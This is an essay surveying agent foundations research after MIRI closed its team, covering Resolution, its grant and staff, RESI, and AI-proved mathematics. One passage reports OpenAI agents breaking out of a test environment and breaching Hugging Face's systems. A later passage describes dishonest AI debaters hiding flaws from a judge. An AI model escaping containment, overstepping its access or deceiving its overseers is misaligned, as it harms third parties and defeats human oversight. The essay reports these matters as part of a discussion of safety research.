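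Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete description of this kind to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, had inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming much more than inspiration. He would also have expected a very promising programme to have more strong advocates among AI researchers. Some researchers supported other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction, so he doubted that they were simply prejudiced against MIRI.

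He recognised that a lack of advocates could be misleading, since he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He also agreed with MIRI that basic science has an outstanding record of finding important truths nobody could have predicted, and he expected parts of his assessment to be wrong.

Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the programme depended on advanced AI looking very different from the systems of 2017. But the leading systems are still neural networks, and Resolution describes learning from human feedback as today's primary alignment technique. Dewey and Aschenbrenner have both been right so far about which methods would dominate.

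It is less clear that these methods produce AI that people can trust. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This fits Resolution's complaint that the companies' methods work without giving much insight into whether or when they will fail. But one incident does not refute Aschenbrenner, who expected alignment research to improve as models did and never claimed that it was on track.

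According to Resolution, researchers have proved for some learning algorithms that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training, but nobody has proved this for neural networks. Instead of attempting that proof, Resolution hopes to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to move actual training as close to those assumptions as possible.

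One critic of Wentworth's postmortem called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. The critic also complained that theorists sometimes assume unlimited computing power, or a strict boundary between an agent and the world. A defender replied that machine learning researchers do the same, since their standard proof that neural networks can approximate any function also ignores how much computing power is needed. The defender added that agent foundations researchers had tried much harder than machine learning researchers to avoid assuming a boundary. The defender was right on both points, but neither point shows that agent foundations results apply to any real system.

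*Agent foundations* explains why its author plans no experiments. On this view, agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, so theorists can study it without examining any particular system. The research is harder because they have not yet settled which mathematical objects describe agency. An opponent compared the field to string theory, because both concentrate on things that nobody can test.

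Kosoy's position is more convincing. She wants mathematical theory and experiments designed to test it. A general theory of agents should be true of existing agents, and researchers now have many to examine.

Theory's poor record also partly reflects how few people have tried. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one person said that only MIRI and some academics had come close to seriously looking for a physics-like theory of intelligence, while far more effort had gone into improving deep learning. The failure to find one is therefore less informative, although more people would probably have joined the search if they had seen early signs of success.

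### What people concluded from MIRI

A newcomer who could not judge the mathematics could still look at what its sponsors did. Kosoy thought many people had done this when MIRI "essentially declared defeat". She knew MIRI well as a research associate it funded, but she was not an employee and did not know its secrets. She had mostly felt uncomfortable discussing its faults while it paid her, though she said nobody there had ever pressured her.

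When people give up on their own idea after a decade, their decision deserves to be taken seriously, because they had strong reasons to keep believing in it. But it is evidence only for what they actually concluded. MIRI said it ended its agent foundations team for lack of time. If that was the only reason, the decision adds little for someone who has already weighed the deadline argument.

A reader of *What just happened?* dated the pessimism much earlier. Yudkowsky had said in an interview that he did his "crying in 2015", and the reader took this to mean that he already expected superintelligence to arrive before alignment was solved. MIRI's theorists worked for another nine years, so pessimism among its leaders did not by itself stop the research.

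The verdict also covered only the programme MIRI had funded. One LessWrong commenter agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that this work probably would not yield many useful results, but rejected the conclusion that all agent foundations research was hopeless. The commenter was optimistic about natural abstractions, Wentworth's work on the concepts that different minds share, and about singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn and generalise. As far as the commenter knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had never considered singular learning theory. Soares did consider natural abstractions, and in 2022 he counted it among the few approaches that addressed the hard part of the problem.

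This is a good reply to anyone who treats MIRI's decision as a judgment on all theory, but it supports agent foundations less than it may seem to, because singular learning theory is about neural networks more than about agents. Resolution, whose founders include some of the theory's leading researchers, expects the theory to show when to intervene in a network's training but not what behaviour to aim for.

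Natural abstractions is closer to agent foundations, and evidence on it is mixed. One participant in the postmortem discussion cited an experiment suggesting that different networks represent things in similar ways, even on unfamiliar data. Another thought this fell far short of what Wentworth needs. People could use the idea to redirect an advanced AI system only if its concepts matched theirs closely enough for them to find and change its goal, and this participant considered such a close match very unlikely.

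Another of Kosoy's reasons to discount MIRI's verdict was that MIRI was partly to blame. She thought it had been something of an echo chamber, had paid too little attention to earlier research and was poorly organised. In her view, it had made important progress but missed a chance to do much more. She also considered its extreme pessimism overconfident, because if people understand agency as badly as MIRI believed, they should be pessimistic but also less sure of their predictions, including their timelines.

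MIRI did not have a single opinion anyway, since Duncan Sabien was the employee who later praised the agent foundations team so highly.

MIRI's agent foundations team closed in June 2024, too late to influence people who had chosen other research by 2023. But those people could have mistaken the failure of MIRI's engineering projects in 2020 for the failure of agent foundations, or read in 2022 that Soares did not expect theory to succeed in time.

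### When AI can prove the theorems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its unreleased AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, about one attempt in eleven led to a result OpenAI thought worth publishing. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. ETV Bharat lists mathematical logic, which includes Löb's theorem, among the fields covered.

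Much of this remains unconfirmed. A computer can check a proof step by step if someone first translates it into a formal language called Lean. OpenAI warned that results without such a translation might contain errors, and about 42 per cent of the main results had been translated, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

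Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the work. OpenAI has not named the model or published its prompts, and the mathematicians who advised it on the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A few results, including one about the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the fixed procedure OpenAI used for most of the others.

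If most of the proofs survive checking, AI can now do in hours some work that would take a specialist months or years. This would speed up only part of agent foundations. In the tiling problem, for example, researchers have to decide what it means for an agent to trust its successor, express this as a formal condition, prove that the condition survives self-modification, and judge whether the theorem is relevant to real AI systems. OpenAI gave its model problems to solve, so the release is mainly evidence about the proving step. Demski and his colleagues already had a theorem for agents that decide case by case, but they lacked a justifiable assumption to base it on.

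How much time AI saves depends on whether it speeds up finding definitions as well as proving theorems. Suppose, hypothetically, that a problem takes ten years, of which researchers spend eight finding the right definitions and two proving theorems. If AI makes the proving ten times faster, the total falls only to 8.2 years. If it also halves the time spent on definitions, the total falls to 4.2 years.

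AI might well help with definitions indirectly, because a theorist who can find out in an afternoon that a proposed definition has absurd consequences can try many more definitions. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Willison (2026) quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao imagines large collaborations in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, but in agent foundations the creative parts take up much of the time.

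Resolution makes the stronger claim that theory makes research easier to automate. AI agents can now run experiments and do serious mathematics, but people who rely on them need to distinguish real progress from apparent progress. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds. They want researchers to build theories that explain experiments and then test the theories' predictions in new experiments, so that a false result has to pass two different kinds of check.

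Suppose AI agents produce 100 ideas, one of which is good. Experiments and proofs each pass the good idea but also wrongly pass a tenth of the bad ones. After experiments alone, about ten bad ideas remain. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, only about one bad idea survives both, so about half of the remaining ideas are good. This advantage disappears when the checks share a mistake. A proof and an experiment that both use a poor definition of trust could agree and still be irrelevant to whether people can trust the AI.

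Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that AI models do not yet have as much judgment for this as the best human researchers. They plan to rely on people for that judgment while collecting data that models might learn from. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not secretly working against them.

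The order of events is a problem here too. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that AI systems will be able to help people build more powerful AI long before they can help with alignment. Before joining Resolution, Gillen worried that its work on automation might contribute to this. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid research that could make AI more capable in general, and he is not sure how much AI will speed up his own work. Automation also helps the experimenters, whose AI agents can already test remedies for known faults.

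The mathematicians advising OpenAI said that publication is only a first step, because people still need time to understand the results and connect them with existing knowledge. People relying on a safety guarantee might not have to follow every step of a computer-checked proof, but they would have to understand exactly what it guaranteed and whether its assumptions held for the system in question. They could not learn this from Lean or from having more theorems.

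This could make it harder for newcomers to get started. Kosoy has said her programme has room for strong mathematicians who can make progress on fairly concrete problems, even if they contribute little to the philosophy. If AI takes over those problems, newcomers will have to begin with the conceptual work, which takes longest to learn and is hardest for funders to judge.

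## New employers for theorists after 2024

MIRI's former agent foundations researchers had no common employer for about two years. A few small organisations paid for theory then, but those that were hiring mostly studied neural networks. In June 2026 a much larger nonprofit, now called Resolution, began hiring theorists of several kinds, and by early September it had an agent foundations team of five. In August, three computer scientists, two of them cryptographers, announced another theory institute. Experienced theorists had far better prospects in late 2026 than in 2024, but beginners' prospects had improved much less.

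### The small organisations

CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group, was still tiny in 2025, and its award that year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was enough to pay for about one more person.

Alex Altair's small group, Dovetail, studies whether anything that reliably behaves like an agent must be built like one. In principle, a system with no beliefs or goals could behave like an agent by looking up the right response to every situation in a gigantic table. Nobody could build a table that big, so a system of limited size may need something like beliefs and goals to behave equally well. With a proof of this, researchers would know what to look for inside an AI system.

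Orthogonal may no longer be active, since it had dropped out of the yearly reviews by 2025. The ILIAD conference gives theorists a place to meet, but they still need someone else to pay them.

Other organisations hired theorists to study neural networks. Timaeus, founded in 2023 and since merged into Resolution, develops singular learning theory. Many settings of a network's internal numbers can result in the same behaviour, and the theory uses the geometry of those settings to explain which behaviours training tends to produce. Simplex uses computational mechanics, which studies what a system has to keep track of to predict a sequence. Resolution's founders wrote in mid-2026 that Simplex was growing.

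They wrote the same of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI in 2021. (Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*.) ARC has advertised jobs that start by the end of 2026 and pay most people $150,000 to $400,000. It expects to offer full-time jobs straight away only to applicants with a "legible research track-record". Others can come as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expects to invite a third to a half of them to stay.

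ARC's three-month visit is a much shorter trial than the one to four years that Benson-Tilsen had in mind for testing whether someone can think afresh about alignment. ARC can probably decide sooner because many of its problems are already mathematical. An organisation looking for people who can find the right question would learn less from such a short visit.

### How Resolution began

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, announced a nonprofit called Sequent with colleagues from the institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus. They soon renamed it Resolution. Irving had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish the training of AI systems from human feedback. The other founders included Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who had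 helped run the Alignment Project. Most staff were to work together in Berkeley, with others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

Irving explained his reasons in an interview with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, recorded on 29 June 2026. He thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two or three years, though he hopes it will take longer. He also expects AI systems to change in important ways when they pass human ability, and experiments on today's models can't provide data from beyond that point.

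Irving's example of how training can go wrong is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did so fairly well. They then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism when answering questions, but it would write racist poems. Reed suggested that a more capable model would not make this mistake. Irving agreed that better models might generalise better, but thought developers were relying on this too heavily.

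Theory is another way to study systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can write down a mathematical model of a superintelligence and ask whether a safety method would work on it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies hardly do this. He thinks experiments have worked so well for them that they find it hard to try anything else.

He described one problem with debate between AI systems that Resolution might study this way. Debate, which Wentworth's imaginary Bob worked on, depends on honesty being the winning strategy. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes to test the idea with people. Her debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but she got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could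 say only that there was probably a flaw, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it.

Irving says that this problem is easy to state mathematically but that nobody has a good solution. It also affects other ways of using AI to supervise AI. Work on it is theoretical alignment research, but it differs from most agent foundations work because the researchers already know what they are trying to prove. Much of Resolution's work will probably be of this kind.

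### Why the founders wanted a large organisation

Resolution originally aimed to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders argued that existing theory groups were too small to change how companies build the most advanced AI, especially if superintelligence was only two or three years away. They expected the best ideas to come from combining fields. For example, a proof that honesty is a stable strategy in debate is useless if training never leads to that strategy, and a theory of learning might show whether training does. If separate organisations shared ideas only every six months, they would have few chances to make such connections in time.

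The founders also had practical reasons. They planned to use a lot of AI in their research, which is expensive, and thought one large organisation could raise the money more easily than several small ones. AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who cannot protect them, and good security costs less per researcher when more researchers share it.

They did not want to do the work inside an AI company because they believed safety research there had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them experimental. They also thought an independent group could speak more freely if it found only obstacles. In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted their remark that "we might need to yell" and welcomed the new organisation partly for its independence.

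In a large organisation, a few leaders who lose faith in a programme can end it, as MIRI's theorists knew. Resolution tries to reduce this danger by giving each research director substantial control over their area's direction, culture and hiring, although all the directors report to Irving.

Agent foundations was a minor item in the original plan. The launch announcement listed it under game theory, alongside incentive design and the study of programs that can read each other's source code. By the time of the interview, Irving named it as one of six main areas, along with learning theory, the supervision of AI by AI, complexity theory, philosophy and "personas" (clusters of related character traits that models pick up in training).

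His favourite approach combines personas, learning theory and AI supervision. He thinks agent foundations could help with these by describing what AI systems become in the limit, how much this depends on the path training takes, and what happens when a system reasons about itself. It might even replace some of them. This role is more modest than the one MIRI gave agent foundations, but easier to defend to a funder, because the organisation can succeed even if agent foundations does not.

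### The $160 million grant

In July 2026 Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

Even the base is more than seven times what Coefficient Giving gave MIRI in its four grants between 2016 and 2020. Coefficient Giving may not have changed its mind about agent foundations, though. It was paying for a portfolio of research led by people with strong reputations in machine learning, and Resolution announced the grant before it announced the agent foundations team. Theorists whom the grantmaker might have hesitated to fund directly could now get a salary through an organisation it trusted.

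Resolution says its pay is well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff. One advertisement, *Operations Staff* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, offered $198,000 for a non-research post and described an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had nearly 30 staff in early August, after merging with Timaeus, and was looking for a chief operating officer who would also help raise its next, much larger funding round.

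### The agent foundations team

By early September, Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni had formed Resolution's agent foundations team. At least four of them had done agent foundations research at MIRI. Gillen still recommends *Embedded Agency* as the best way to understand why the team chose its projects.

One project, on concepts, builds on Condensation, Eisenstat's theory of how a mind might organise information so that it can answer a question without going through everything it knows. The project has much in common with Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Another project, on trust and legitimacy, continues the work on tiling that Demski and his colleagues published in 2025. The team is also looking for better foundations for game theory and has left time to explore other ideas.

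Gillen compares the aim to what most engineers in other fields can already do, which is to reason precisely about situations they have never seen and use the results in their designs. AI developers cannot yet do this for a system that has kept learning, changed itself and interacted with other agents. The comparison makes the goal clear, but the team is far from reaching it, since engineers usually rely on theories that others have tested for decades.

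The team joined Resolution with reservations, including Gillen's worry about automation. Its members expected to disagree with some of Resolution's research priorities, and they did not want anyone to take their arrival as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else there. Resolution plans to publish some of its discussions with them about these disagreements. It also intends to publish most of its research quickly, after checking whether it could be misused. This openness would be a change from MIRI, where Demski had found secrecy discouraging.

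The team is a small part of the organisation. If Resolution had 30 staff before the five members joined, the team made up about 14 per cent of the new total. If the team did not grow, its share would fall to about 8 per cent of a staff of 60 and 6 per cent of a staff of 80. Gillen expected to recruit more experienced researchers soon and to take interns and junior researchers later.

Resolution also advertised for philosophers, with a deadline of 30 September, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist (Philosophy)*. Demski has long looked for people who combine philosophy with mathematics, so these jobs could help his team indirectly. But the advertisement asked for experimentally testable philosophical research, and much of agent foundations is not ready for that.

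On 26 October, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) described a project in which Resolution translated work by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka into the formal language Lean. Singular learning theory relies on Hironaka's best-known theorem, which is about smoothing out the singular points of geometric shapes, so the project probably has more to do with the researchers from Timaeus than with agent foundations. Gillen's team does not seem to have announced any new members or results by then.

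### How long the money might last

Irving told Reed that Resolution would not put everything into a single approach even if superintelligence seemed very close. He said that spending more on AI for one area brings diminishing returns, so other areas should keep some of the budget. He also expects people to be arguing about timelines even a week before somebody trains a superintelligence, and he wants staff to know that they will not suddenly lose their jobs because the plan has changed.

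Irving's statement must have reassured people whose last employer had ended their programme because its leaders thought time was running out. But it was only a statement of intent, and he made it before he had to choose between research areas. MIRI's leaders had also supported the theorists for years before they changed their minds.

The larger risk is that Resolution initially has only one funder, Coefficient Giving. Suppose the organisation grows to 60 people and spends $500,000 a year per person, including computing. The base grant would then last about three and a half years, and the full grant a little over five. Both are far longer than a typical research grant lasts, but less than half the time researchers took to produce the first sketches of a theorem for the tiling problem. The money could also run out sooner, because Resolution's founders want to spend heavily on AI.

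The grantmaker has warned of this danger. Its influence extends well beyond Resolution, and it also paid for the 2025 review by Arb Research. Resolution hopes to raise money from other donors once it has results, and thinks the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public may give much more to AI safety. Until Resolution finds other donors, five of the best-known agent foundations researchers could lose their salaries at the same time if one grantmaker changes its policy.

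### An institute led by cryptographers

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) was announced in August 2026. Its founders are Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs; cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start the institute. It is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and plans to bring in mathematicians, economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists.

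RESI's founders hope to do for AI what researchers did for cryptography, with precise definitions of safety, methods that satisfy them, and proofs of what is impossible. People used to invent codes, wait for someone to break them, and then patch them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined exactly what it means for a code to be secure, then designed methods that provably meet the definition under stated assumptions. Many of these methods have survived decades of attack by increasingly powerful computers.

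A standard teaching example shows how such a method can work. A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of being right in all 20 of 20 rounds would be about one in a million. If the friend is right every time, the man can therefore be almost certain that the claim is true without seeing the colours or trusting his friend.

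The main difference between cryptography and agent foundations is that cryptography needs no theory of how the other party thinks. In the tiling problem, a parent agent tries to trust its successor by reasoning about how the successor reasons. A cryptographer would instead assume that the successor might be hostile and design a test or restriction that works anyway. This approach may not need an exact account of what an agent is.

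The method works so well with the balls because the claim is exact and each round is easy to check. "This AI system will do what people intend" is not exact, and a system that answers every question honestly might still do other harm. RESI would have to find definitions that capture what people care about, as agent foundations researchers have tried to do for years. The founders' record in cryptography is a good reason to take the attempt seriously, but people sending secret messages knew what they meant by security before anyone defined it mathematically, and safety for a superintelligence may be much harder to define.

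The two programmes share some questions. RESI may begin with verification and delegation, and it wants to know whether safety guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. Demski and Garrabrant asked similar questions about an agent's successors and its parts. Both groups also want to understand systems before anyone builds them. RESI's founders answer the worry about time by pointing out that cryptographers sometimes made rapid progress once the right people worked on the right questions, and that partial results could help with current systems.

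RESI had not yet chosen the leaders or final topics of its working groups when it described these plans, so it is too early to say how many theorists it will employ. It promises to support junior researchers' careers and protect their credit for work they share early. A young mathematician might find this more attractive than agent foundations, because cryptography already has journals, university posts and senior people who can judge a proof.

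### Who has come back, and who has not

Resolution's new team supports the view that established theorists had lacked money and an employer more than motivation. Demski and Eisenstat had continued their research after leaving MIRI, and they joined within months once an organisation could offer them salaries. The doubts Gillen expressed when he announced the team suggest that they had not become much more optimistic about the work's chances.

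However, the money appeared for reasons connected with the research. Resolution's founders based their plan on using AI to speed up theory, and the case for that plan would have been weaker in 2024. Funders' doubts about what theorists could achieve may therefore have contributed to the shortage of money all along.

Hiring people who already worked on agent foundations is also weak evidence of whether the field can attract new researchers. Better evidence would be a physicist or a new graduate who chose the field because Resolution had made it a plausible career.

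Resolution's founders said at the launch that they had no plans to recruit or train researchers who still needed substantial mentoring. They recognised that this might harm opportunities for beginners, and that hiring experienced people might make it harder for others to start new organisations. The agent foundations team wants to take interns and junior researchers later, which goes further than this policy but may be possible because research directors have control over hiring.

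Salaried theorists can at least take time to teach. If all five members of the team took on apprentices at the rates in the earlier illustration, agent foundations would gain two or three researchers a year, provided someone paid the apprentices while they trained and employed them afterwards. Resolution's founders have asked for ideas about creating posts like university postdocs for younger researchers with their own agendas. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding alignment research elsewhere, which could pay for a few of these posts.
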